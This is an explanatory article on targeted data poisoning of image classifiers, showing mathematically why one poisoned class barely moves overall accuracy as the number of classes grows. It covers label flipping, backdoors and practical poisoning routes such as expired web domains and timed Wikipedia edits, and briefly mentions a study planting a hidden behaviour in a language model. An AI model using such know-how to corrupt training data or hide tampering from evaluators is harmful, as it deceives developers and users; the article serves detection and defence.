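# Why targeted data poisoning is harder to detect than a general loss of accuracy, and how the number of classes matters

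## Classifiers, accuracy and poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. Some attackers want mistakes everywhere, to make the model useless. Others want one particular mistake, such as airplanes labelled as birds, and want the model to work normally otherwise. Developers often judge a classifier by its accuracy, the percentage of examples it labels correctly, and the two attacks can change that percentage by very different amounts.

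### Learning from labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. K is the number of classes. To build a classifier that tells cats from dogs, a developer collects thousands of photographs, each labeled with its class, instead of writing rules by hand. An algorithm then adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the labels.

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) describe the standard procedure in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. The last layer has K units, one per class, and each produces a probability. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the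 labelled class. If a photograph is labelled "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, the loss is about 0.36; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.30. For each small batch of examples, the algorithm works out which change in the parameters would lower the average loss and makes a small change in that direction. One pass through all the data is an epoch. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a fairly small network for 200 epochs.

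The loss calculation uses each label as the dataset records it, without checking it against the picture. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", a confident prediction of "cat" gives a low loss, and training adjusts the parameters towards that prediction. Large networks can fit a great many wrong labels in this way. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error, then failed on new images.

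A good score on the training examples therefore proves very little, so developers hold back a test set that the model never trains on. Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. It varies slightly from one training run to the next even when nothing is wrong, because training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data. Run-to-run variation is the spread in test accuracy among models trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes those random choices.

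### One table, several scores

A confusion matrix gives more detail than the single accuracy percentage. It is a K-by-K table, where K is the number of classes, that counts how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class. The example below uses invented counts for a model with three classes and 100 test images of each.

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck | Recall |
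|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 85 | 12 | 3 | 85% |
| Dog | 10 | 88 | 2 | 88% |
| Truck | 1 | 2 | 97 | 97% |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 85 + 88 + 97 = 270 out of 300, so overall accuracy is 90%. Recall is the share of one class's test examples that the model classifies correctly. In the dog row, that is 88 out of 100, or 88%. The other cells in the row show that the model labeled ten dogs as cats and only two as trucks. Overall accuracy depends only on the diagonal total, so any other table of 300 examples with 270 on the diagonal would give the same 90%.

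Real confusion matrices are also uneven, with some errors much more common than others even without an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues trained an unpoisoned model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 test images per class. The model classified 200 of the 1,000 dogs as cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes as birds.

### Who could tamper with the data

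NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data and either inserts examples or modifies existing ones. In an evasion attack, the adversary instead alters an input to a model that has already been trained. An adversary could plausibly gain control of training data in several ways.

The simplest case is a labelling contractor, since developers often don't label the data themselves. The organisers of the ImageNet competition collected photographs through image search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each one showed. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), several people voted on each image, and at least ten voted on each image in an initial sample from every class to establish how much agreement that class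 required. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the resulting test images by hand, they found five errors. Voting protects against carelessness and probably against a lone dishonest worker, but it would not protect against a dishonest firm that collects the votes and delivers the final labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker with this kind of power, who can swap some labels for others on the permitted list but cannot alter, add or remove images.

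People who supply web data can sometimes change a dataset's images without changing the captions. Some very large datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, and whoever trains on them downloads the images later. If a domain name expires in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. They also described an attack on datasets built from Wikipedia. The site takes snapshots of its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before its snapshot, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a moderator later reverts it.

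At that time Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then at least one group has openly tried. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will pick it up. When the project launched, it was unclear whether enough owners would join or whether the companies would filter the material out. An attacker may need only a little material, though. Nolan (2025) described research by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a large language model.

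The remaining way to poison training data is through federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 clients. In each round the server picked five, which each trained for one epoch on their own images, and then averaged their parameters. The server never sees the images or labels, so a client can relabel its own data as it likes. An attacker could enrol extra devices, break into other people's or bribe their owners. It is less clear how much effect the poisoned data would have. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, attribute data poisoning in such systems to clients, but they also cite work by Bhagoji and colleagues showing that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until it has little effect. The effect presumably depends heavily on how many clients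 are malicious.

A test score is reliable only if the attacker has not altered the test set. A contractor who labels both the training and test sets could label airplanes as birds in both, and the poisoned model's errors would then count as correct answers.

### What the attacker wants, and how the attacker gets it

Untargeted poisoning means corrupting training data to increase a model's errors in general. NIST classifies it as an availability attack because it leaves the victim without a usable model. In an early example from 2008, researchers targeted spam filters that learn from example emails. They wrote spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate messages. A filter trained on this spam learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to reject genuine mail. People turn off a filter if this happens often enough.

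Targeted poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model fails only on chosen inputs. In one of the attacks that Tolpegin and colleagues ran, the malicious clients relabelled all their airplane images as birds, so that the shared model would classify airplanes as birds too. Airplane is the source class, whose examples the attacker wants misclassified, and bird is the target class, which the attacker wants them assigned to. The attacker gains nothing from errors in the other eight classes, which would make the attack more likely to be discovered.

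Researchers disagree on how broadly to define "targeted". NIST reserves the word for attacks on a small number of chosen examples and calls attacks on a whole group "subpopulation poisoning". Tolpegin and colleagues also apply "targeted" to attacks on entire classes, and this broader definition is more useful for questions about accuracy. Zhao and colleagues avoid the disagreement by also grading attacks by scope: a single image, all inputs that share some pattern, one whole class, or many classes. An attack's scope limits how many test images it can make the classifier mislabel that it would otherwise get right.

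Label flipping, which changes the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves, can be used for either targeted or untargeted attacks. Relabelling airplanes as birds, for example, is targeted. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use an untargeted version, in which the attacker looks for the labels whose change would push training furthest from the direction honest data would give, regardless of class.

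A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The first well-known case was BadNets, in 2017. According to NIST, the researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to the target class. The network learned to assign any image with the patch to that class, while still classifying other images normally. A backdoor attacker also has to get the trigger into the test inputs, whereas an attacker who has flipped airplane labels can wait for any photograph of an airplane.

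Label flipping and backdoors can overlap, because "label flipping" describes the change to the training data and "backdoor" describes how the trained model behaves. An attack called FLIP plants a backdoor by changing only labels. It first trains a model on conventionally backdoored images and records how the parameters develop, then searches for labels that would make another model, trained on clean images, develop in the same way. When Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP on CIFAR-10, it changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels (3%) and none of the images. The resulting model classified 99.7% of source-class test images containing the trigger as the target class.

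That 99.7% is an attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Even in models trained on correct labels, Dey and Islam found a rate of 6.1% for dogs assigned to "cat" and 0.1% for trucks assigned to "deer". For plain label flipping, which needs no trigger, the rate is the confusion-matrix cell for the source and target classes divided by the number of test images in that row. In the invented table above, the dog-to-cat rate is 10% without an attack.

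### Ten, a hundred and a thousand classes

Three image collections are convenient for studying the effect of K, the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same image format and total size, but Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 100 classes for it, in 20 groups of five such as trees (maple, oak, palm, pine, willow). The version of ImageNet that the competition used from 2012 to 2014 has 1,000 classes.

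| Benchmark | K | Class share in the test set | Training images per class | Test images per class | Test images in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 500 | 100 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1,280 | 50 | 50,000 |

Class share is the fraction of a dataset's examples that belong to a given class, and it equals 1/K when the classes are the same size. The classes are the same size in all three test sets, but ImageNet's training classes are slightly uneven, with 732 to 1,300 images each. ImageNet's 50 test images per class come from what the organisers called the validation set. There is also an official test set with 100 images per class, but the organisers released it without labels, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation images.

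Besides K, the rows differ in the number of images per class and in how alike the classes look. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same total number of images, so each class in CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many. ImageNet has more training images per class than CIFAR-100 but fewer test images per class. Nguyen and colleagues rate the separation between classes as medium in CIFAR-10 and low in CIFAR-100, and ImageNet's thousand classes include 120 breeds of dog. A difference between results on ten classes and on a thousand may therefore be partly due to the number of images or the similarity of the classes. The confusion matrix also grows from 100 cells to 10,000 and then to a million, which is one reason a developer might prefer to look at a single number.

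Suppose a developer trains a classifier on poisoned data and checks only its overall accuracy on a clean test set. What accuracy would the developer see if the attacker had made the classifier label one class as another, and what if the attacker had damaged every class? Would the answer change as the number of classes, K, goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000?

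## How overall accuracy averages away the failure of one class

When all classes are the same size, overall accuracy is the average of their recalls. An attack that ruins only one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points with ten classes, 1 point with a hundred and 0.1 points with a thousand. An attack that takes 10 points from the recall of every class lowers overall accuracy by 10 points in all three cases.

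### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose a test set has N examples, nᵢ of them in class i, and the model classifies cᵢ of those nᵢ correctly. Class i then adds cᵢ/N to overall accuracy. That fraction equals nᵢ/N, the class's share of the test set, times cᵢ/nᵢ, its recall. Writing sᵢ for the share and rᵢ for the recall, overall accuracy A is

A = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … = Σ sᵢrᵢ

with one term for each of the K classes. In the invented table of cats, dogs and trucks, every share is 1/3, and a third of 85% + 88% + 97% is 90%, the same figure as before. The identity is a standard one. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *recall_score*, a function in a popular Python library, recall averaged with these weights "is equal to accuracy".

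The shares belong to the test set, so they stay fixed as long as the developer tests the clean model and the poisoned model on the same examples. Only the recalls can change, and the change in overall accuracy is

ΔA = Σ sᵢΔrᵢ

where Δ stands for the poisoned model's figure minus the clean model's.

Now suppose that the attack lowers only the source class's recall. All the other terms are zero, so overall accuracy falls by the source class's share times the recall it lost. A class can't lose more recall than it had, as *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) points out for its own attack on single classes. The drop in accuracy is therefore at most the share times the former recall. Since recall can't exceed 100%, the drop is never more than the share itself, which is 1/K when the K classes are equal in size.

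If every class loses d points instead, the overall loss is the sum of d times each share. The shares add up to 1, so overall accuracy falls by exactly d points, regardless of K.

The table below assumes classes of equal size that all start at 80% recall. In the third and fourth columns, recall for the source class falls to 0% and the other classes stay at 80%.

| K | Highest possible loss from one class | Loss when one class falls from 80% to 0% | Overall accuracy after that | Loss when every class loses 10 points |
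|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 40 points | 40% | 10 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 8 points | 72% | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 0.8 points | 79.2% | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.08 points | 79.92% | 10 points |

When a model has only two classes, the failure of one noticeably lowers overall accuracy. With a thousand classes, a developer who rounds to one decimal place would see accuracy fall only from 80.0% to 79.9%, even though the model no longer recognises any examples of the source class.

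If an attacker targets several classes, overall accuracy can fall by at most the fraction of the test set in those classes. For m of K equal classes, that limit is m/K. Wiping out ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, the same limit as for one CIFAR-100 class.

By the same formula, a developer can't tell from a drop in overall accuracy alone how the loss is spread across classes. A fall of 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 could mean that every class lost half a point, which is hardly worth worrying about, or that one class lost 50 points. On ImageNet, a fall of only 0.1 points could mean that the model lost all its accuracy on one class. If other classes improve, overall accuracy may not fall at all.

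### Airplanes relabelled as birds

Tolpegin and colleagues measured all the quantities in the formula for their airplane-to-bird attack on CIFAR-10. Averaged over ten runs, airplane recall fell by 6.28 points, bird recall rose by 1.58 points, and the recalls of the other eight classes rose by 0.34 points in total. Each class has a share of one tenth, so the change in overall accuracy is

(−6.28 + 1.58 + 0.34) / 10 = −0.436

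or a loss of about 0.44 points. In a test set of 10,000 images, the model gets about 63 more airplanes wrong, but it also gets about 16 more birds and 3 or 4 other images right, for a net loss of 44.

Accuracy on birds probably rose because training on airplanes labelled "bird" raised the probability that the network gives to "bird" in general, so it recognized some real birds that it used to miss. This gain and the small gains in other classes made up for almost a third of the loss on airplanes. When the attackers relabelled dogs as cats, the gains made up for about half of the loss, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, although accuracy on dogs fell about as much as accuracy on airplanes had. Relabelling one class as another can therefore lower overall accuracy by less than the source class's losses alone would.

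Here are the airplane figures again, with the same changes in recall carried over to larger numbers of classes:

| Contribution to overall accuracy, in points | K = 10 (CIFAR-10) | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source class | −0.628 | −0.0628 | −0.0063 |
| Target class | +0.158 | +0.0158 | +0.0016 |
| All other classes together | +0.034 | +0.0034 | +0.0003 |
| Total | −0.436 | −0.0436 | −0.0044 |
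| Net loss of correct answers | 44 in 10,000 | about 4 in 10,000 | about 2 in 50,000 |

The last row uses the sizes of the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test sets. An attack that makes the model miss 6% more of a class adds only two errors in 50,000 images, far fewer than the number that would vary between ordinary runs.

Only the K = 10 column is based on measurements. The other two assume that an attack on a problem with more classes would change the source and target recalls by the same amounts, and that all the remaining classes together would still change by only 0.34 points. The second assumption is much less reliable, because there are eight remaining classes when K = 10 and 998 when K = 1,000.

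Tolpegin and colleagues made a similar extrapolation, writing that targeted attacks become "much more stealthy" where the data contain 100 classes or more, as in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They tested the attack only on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, both of which have ten classes. They reasoned that the attack has little effect on classes other than the source and the target. That is just as true with ten classes, so it can't by itself explain why a hundred would be better for the attacker. The explanation also needs the weight of each class in overall accuracy, 1/K. They used this weight elsewhere in the paper, where they scaled a graph of overall accuracy against source recall at 1:10 because there were ten classes. An equivalent graph for ImageNet would need a scale of 1:1,000. Their remark therefore looks right for overall accuracy, provided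 that the damage stays inside the source class.

A factor of 1/K also appears in a limit on how much accuracy is lost to wrong training labels. *Poison to Detect* (2025) considers clients in federated learning who suspect the server of sending them a tampered model. To check, a client relabels some of its own examples and tests how the returned model performs on them. If the server is honest, these wrong labels slightly reduce the accuracy of everyone's model, and the paper bounds this loss. Each client relabels examples from the rarest class in its data, which makes up at most 1/K of its examples. If it relabels a fraction α of that class, and the clients who do this hold a fraction f of all the data, then at most fα/K of all labels are wrong. The loss of accuracy is at most a constant times fα/K, plus a term for differences between the clients' data. That term doesn't shrink as K grows.

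In one experiment on medical images with nine classes, ten of twenty clients relabelled 35% of their rarest class. The formula predicts a loss of 0.5 × 0.35 / 9, or 1.9%, and accuracy settled about 2 points lower. This agreement is limited evidence for the formula, because the derivation doesn't specify the constant and the figures match only if it is about 1. The 1/K also arises for a different reason here, since a class with fewer training examples has fewer labels to flip. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern but doesn't prove the same ceiling.

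### Damage outside the source class

The source class's own failure can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/K, but damage that spreads to the other classes doesn't shrink in the same way as K grows. If those K − 1 classes lose an average of ε points, overall accuracy falls by a further ε(K − 1)/K, which is nearly ε when K is large.

Zhao and Lao took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained it on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned, with truck as the source class and airplane as the target. Their own method, which altered the images as well as the truck labels, lowered truck recall by 51.14 points, while recall for the other nine classes fell by a net total of 4.14 points. Overall accuracy therefore fell by about 5.5 points, of which trucks account for 5.1.

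A cruder attack, run for comparison, labelled all the poisoned images "airplane", regardless of what they showed. Accuracy fell by only 18.42 points on trucks, but by 32.65 on deer and 22.44 on frogs. Averaged over all ten classes, it fell by about 15 points. This attack harmed truck accuracy much less than the first attack did, but it reduced overall accuracy nearly three times as much, so a developer would have been far more likely to notice it.

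On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao's method lowered accuracy on the source class by 62 points, a drop of only 0.062 points in overall accuracy, or 31 images out of 50,000. They found it harder than on CIFAR-10 to preserve accuracy on the other classes. They suggest this may be because separating one class's features from those of all the others gets more difficult as the number of classes grows. Another 31 mistakes among the nearly 50,000 images of other classes would double the drop in overall accuracy, so when there are many classes, damage to the others may reveal the attack. But the failure of the source class itself still lowers overall accuracy by no more than a tenth of a point.

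Gains in other classes can also hide one class's loss completely. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) examines ImageNet models trained on random crops of the photographs, a routine technique with no attacker involved. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on some classes by as much as 20 percentage points. Recall for "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47%. Because ImageNet has a thousand classes, that 16-point loss amounts to only 0.016 points of overall accuracy, which gains in other classes easily outweighed.

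Part of this drop was an artefact of the labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class, and when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any label that human reviewers had found plausible, the model did best on barn spiders with the smallest crops. Whatever caused the drop, a developer who watched only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and had no reason to look at spiders.

A class can fail completely without an attack. *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification* (2026) includes CIFAR-100 results for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to written descriptions. Mean accuracy over the 100 classes was 67%, but accuracy on individual classes ranged from 0% to 99%. Raising the worst class to 67% would have increased overall accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points.

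### Why a larger number of classes does not expose the attack

More classes might instead make targeted poisoning easier to detect. A ten-class model often confuses dogs with cats, so a few more such errors would be hard to notice. With a thousand classes, most pairs are almost never confused, so it should be easier to notice if the model suddenly put half the examples of one class into another that looks nothing like it.

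If a model misclassifies a hundred airplanes as birds, the pattern might look suspicious to someone who checked the airplane row of the confusion matrix. But overall accuracy counts only the correct predictions on the diagonal, so it falls by the same amount whether those airplanes all become birds or scatter over every other class. Each extra class also makes the source class, here airplanes, a smaller share of the total. A developer who checks each class's recall separately avoids this averaging, so whether more classes help with that check is a separate question.

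If the source class's recall was equal to overall accuracy, its complete failure removes exactly 1/K of that accuracy, whatever the level. With a hundred classes, that is 0.8 points out of 80, or 0.6 out of 60. Models often score lower when they have more classes to choose from, which makes a loss of a given size a larger proportion of their accuracy, but a source class with lower recall also loses fewer points when it fails.

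### Classes of unequal size

Real datasets are rarely as balanced as CIFAR-10. When classes are unequal, failure on the source class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, which may be far above or below 1/K. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) used recordings of traffic at road junctions in Melbourne, sorted into six kinds of vehicle. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Failure on trucks could therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points and failure on cars by up to 84.4, compared with 16.7 for any one of six equal classes.

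Dahme gives a general bound in which overall accuracy falls by at most β, the fraction of training examples that belong to the source class, regardless of the model's architecture or the method of attack. For the source class's contribution to the loss, this is the earlier result with β in place of 1/K. The general bound also needs a couple of conditions that its wording omits.

The bound counts only the source class. An attack that relabels trucks but also makes the model worse at recognising buses can lower overall accuracy by more than the trucks' share, just as Zhao and Lao's cruder attack lowered accuracy by more than the 10 points that a single CIFAR-10 class can account for. Side effects on a very large class matter most. In Dahme's data, one point of recall for cars affects overall accuracy as much as 31 points for trucks, so a slight drop in recall for cars would easily push the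 loss past the bound. A slight rise would offset some of the loss on trucks, which may help to explain why overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% in an experiment where the poisoned model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars.

The bound also has to use the source class's share of the test set. Dahme defines β by the training data, which makes no difference if the developer splits one collection at random, because the two shares will be nearly equal. Developers don't always do this. According to *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2024), researchers who study unequal classes often train a model on unbalanced data but report its overall accuracy on a balanced test set.

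*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which a class's share of the training data differs widely from its share of the test set. A small classifier learned from 400 photographs each of cats, dogs and automobiles, but only 90 of trucks, so trucks were 7% of the training data. The test set had 150 photographs of each class, so trucks were 25% of it. The model recognised 13 of the 150 trucks and mistook 103 for automobiles, and its overall accuracy was 50.3%. If it had recognised as many trucks as automobiles (134), overall accuracy would have been 70.5%. The weakness in one class therefore lowered overall accuracy by 20 points, almost three times the trucks' share of the training data but less than their share of the test set. The data had not been poisoned, but a failure caused by relabelling trucks would have had the same weight in overall accuracy.

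A balanced test set therefore helps the defender when the targeted class is rare. If Dahme's test set had contained equal numbers of all six vehicles, failure on the trucks could have lowered overall accuracy by up to 16.7 points instead of 2.7. A developer who can't collect more recordings of trucks can get the same weighting by calculating balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recalls for each class. But *A Skew-Sensitive Evaluation Framework for Imbalanced Data Classification* (2020) also notes that balanced accuracy and ordinary accuracy are identical when the classes are already equal in size, as they are in the test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In those test sets, the source class already has a weight of 1/K, so balancing can't raise it.

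The same paper proposes a more flexible average, in which the developer weights each class by its importance. If trucks had a weight of 0.2, complete failure on trucks could lower the average by up to 20 points, regardless of the number of classes. But the weights must add up to 1, so a higher weight for trucks leaves less for the other classes. A developer with a thousand classes would have to guess in advance which few an attacker might target, and an attacker who knew the weights could choose a different class.

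## How large an accuracy drop must be to stand out from chance

Training the same network twice on the same clean data usually gives two slightly different accuracies. On CIFAR-10 the gap is typically 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and a gap of more than 0.4 points is unusual, so a developer who sees a smaller drop has little reason to suspect poisoning. If only one class is affected, its recall can fall by about 4 points on CIFAR-10, or about 40 points on CIFAR-100, before overall accuracy drops by 0.4 points. On ImageNet, recall for one class can fall to zero without lowering overall accuracy by that much.

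### Luck in training and luck in the test images

Besides run-to-run variation, an accuracy figure has sampling error, because the test images are a small sample of all the photographs a model might have to classify. Another sample would have been a little easier or harder for the same model.

The usual measure of such spread is the standard deviation. About two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% within two. For a model with accuracy a and a test set of n images, the standard deviation due to sampling is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, this is 0.23 percentage points.

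Sampling error matters most in an unpaired comparison, where the two models classify different test images. In a paired comparison, both models classify the same images, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and hardly changes the difference. This leaves the run-to-run variation, which is smaller. A small drop is therefore easier to detect when the test set is kept fixed.

### Repeated training on CIFAR-10

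Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.56 points. After 64 epochs, the longest training, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan's later paper, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), reports standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.16 points for a faster network, based on 10,000 runs at each of six settings.

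Jordan also found that the errors of fully trained networks are nearly independent, so a run that gets one image wrong is about as likely as any other run to get a second image wrong. For example, 36.2% of the 64-epoch networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If those two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% actually did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

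When errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. If a fraction εᵢ of runs get image i wrong, the variance of accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An image that every network gets right, or that every network gets wrong, adds nothing to this sum. An image that half the networks get right adds the most, 0.25. For the 64-epoch networks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The variation would be the same if about 840 of the 10,000 images were coin tosses and the results on the rest were certain. The sampling formula above ignores these differences between images, so it overstates the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5.

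Most run-to-run variation is luck with particular test images. Jordan estimates that with an unlimited supply of test images, the standard deviation between runs would be only 0.033 points. In another experiment, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. A developer can therefore check a disappointing score by testing the same model on fresh images, where the effect of bad luck should mostly disappear but damage from poisoning should remain.

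Fixing the random seed would be much less useful. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.26 points over 100 ordinary runs of one CIFAR-10 network, and still 0.21 when the runs differed only in a single random bit of the starting parameters. Changing a few training labels would presumably disturb training at least as much, so a clean model and a poisoned one would differ by chance even if they shared a seed.

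### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Measurements for CIFAR-100 come from smaller studies. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained ten networks on each of three kinds of graphics processor. Accuracy averaged about 73.4%, with standard deviations of 0.16, 0.23 and 0.25 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) found a similar standard deviation of 0.22 points with a different network.

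More recent, indirect evidence comes from *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025), which used 75 seeds to study ways to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. With the four steadiest methods, accuracy on the remaining classes had a standard deviation of 0.19 to 0.25 points between training seeds. Those figures combine CIFAR-100 with a version that groups its images into 20 classes.

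Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried 50 seeds on each of three ImageNet models. The standard deviations in accuracy were 0.08 to 0.11 points, and each model's best and worst runs were less than half a point apart. Picard thought the experiment probably underestimated the variation, because all the runs of a model started from the same pretrained parameters. Any underestimate seems to be small, since the standard deviation was 0.12 points when Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet networks from scratch.

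Accuracy probably varies less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 mainly because ImageNet's test set is five times as large. By the formula above, that difference alone would reduce 0.23 points to 0.10.

### From a drop in accuracy to a loss of recall

Suppose a developer has one model trained on clean data and one trained on suspect data. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference in accuracy between two clean models has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. About 95% of pairs of clean models will then differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or roughly 2.8σ. This is a reasonable threshold, t, for a visible drop. If σ is 0.15 percentage points, t is about 0.42 points.

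If the classes are equal in size and only the source class changes, a loss of Δr points of recall lowers overall accuracy by Δr/K. The drop is visible only if Δr/K is greater than t, which means

Δr > K × t

With a threshold of 0.4 points, the smallest visible loss of recall in one class is 4 points for ten classes and 40 points for a hundred. For a thousand classes it would be 400 points, which is impossible because recall can fall by at most 100 points. The table repeats the calculation with a typical σ for each dataset.

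| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Run-to-run standard deviation | 0.15 points | 0.23 points | 0.10 points |
| Smallest visible drop in overall accuracy | 0.42 points | 0.64 points | 0.28 points |
| Smallest visible loss of source recall | 4.2 points | 64 points | 277 points (impossible) |
| The same, if the models face different test images | 6.4 points | about 120 points (impossible) | about 530 points (impossible) |

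Accuracy on ImageNet varies less by chance, but not nearly enough to offset the larger number of classes. If an attacker made the model misclassify every image in a class it used to recognise 76% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by 0.076 percentage points, about a quarter of the smallest drop that would stand out from chance.

If a CIFAR-100 class with 73% recall fails completely, overall accuracy falls by 0.73 points, just above the 0.64-point threshold. A developer could still easily miss the failure, because chance variation in either the clean or the poisoned run can shrink the measured drop. The drop would exceed the threshold in only about 60% of such comparisons. If an attack lowered accuracy by exactly 0.64 points on average, the measured drop would exceed the threshold half the time.

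Gains in other classes also help the attacker. Tolpegin and colleagues' attack lowered airplane recall by 6.3 points, well above the 4.2 in the table, but such gains reduced the overall drop in accuracy to 0.44 points. If their models varied about as much as Jordan's, that drop was barely detectable, and the 0.3-point drop from relabelling dogs as cats would have been indistinguishable from chance variation.

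A developer with only two models can still estimate the threshold by counting the test images that exactly one of them gets right. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that two ordinary CIFAR-10 runs gave different answers on 5.7% of the test images. Their breakdown implies that exactly one model was right on about 492 images, 246 for each model. If each model had an equal chance of being the one that was right on each of these images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √492, or about 22 images. That puts the threshold at 43 images, or 0.43 points, almost the same as the figure from Jordan's 60,000 runs. The same method gives 0.26 points for ImageNet and 0.80 for CIFAR-100, which is somewhat higher than the figure in the table.

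Jordan proves a lower limit on run-to-run variation for networks that are well calibrated as a group, which roughly means that if 30% of runs call certain images cats, 30% of those images are cats. For such networks, the variance is at least the error rate divided by nK. For a fixed error rate and test set, the standard deviation can therefore fall no faster than 1/√K, while the weight of the source class falls as 1/K. This leaves the defender worse off than if both fell at the same rate. In practice, variation is far above the limit. For Jordan's ImageNet networks, the limit is less than 0.01 points, and the measured variation is 0.12 points.

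### How large the test set would have to be

A larger test set reduces the variation, so it can reveal smaller drops. Let d be the share of test images that exactly one of two clean models gets right. The difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of √(d/n). To see a loss of recall Δr, written as a fraction, the developer needs Δr/K to be at least 1.96 × √(d/n), which gives

n ≥ 3.84 × d × (K/Δr)²

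The number of test images therefore grows with the square of K. If d stays the same, ten times as many classes require a hundred times as many test images in total, or ten times as many per class. The table shows how many test images it would take to detect a 10-point loss of recall in one class, using values of d calculated from Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
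|---|---|---|---|
| Images that exactly one model gets right (d) | 4.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Test images needed | 1,900 | 640,000 | 34 million |
| Test images needed per class | 190 | 6,400 | 34,000 |
| Actual test images per class | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

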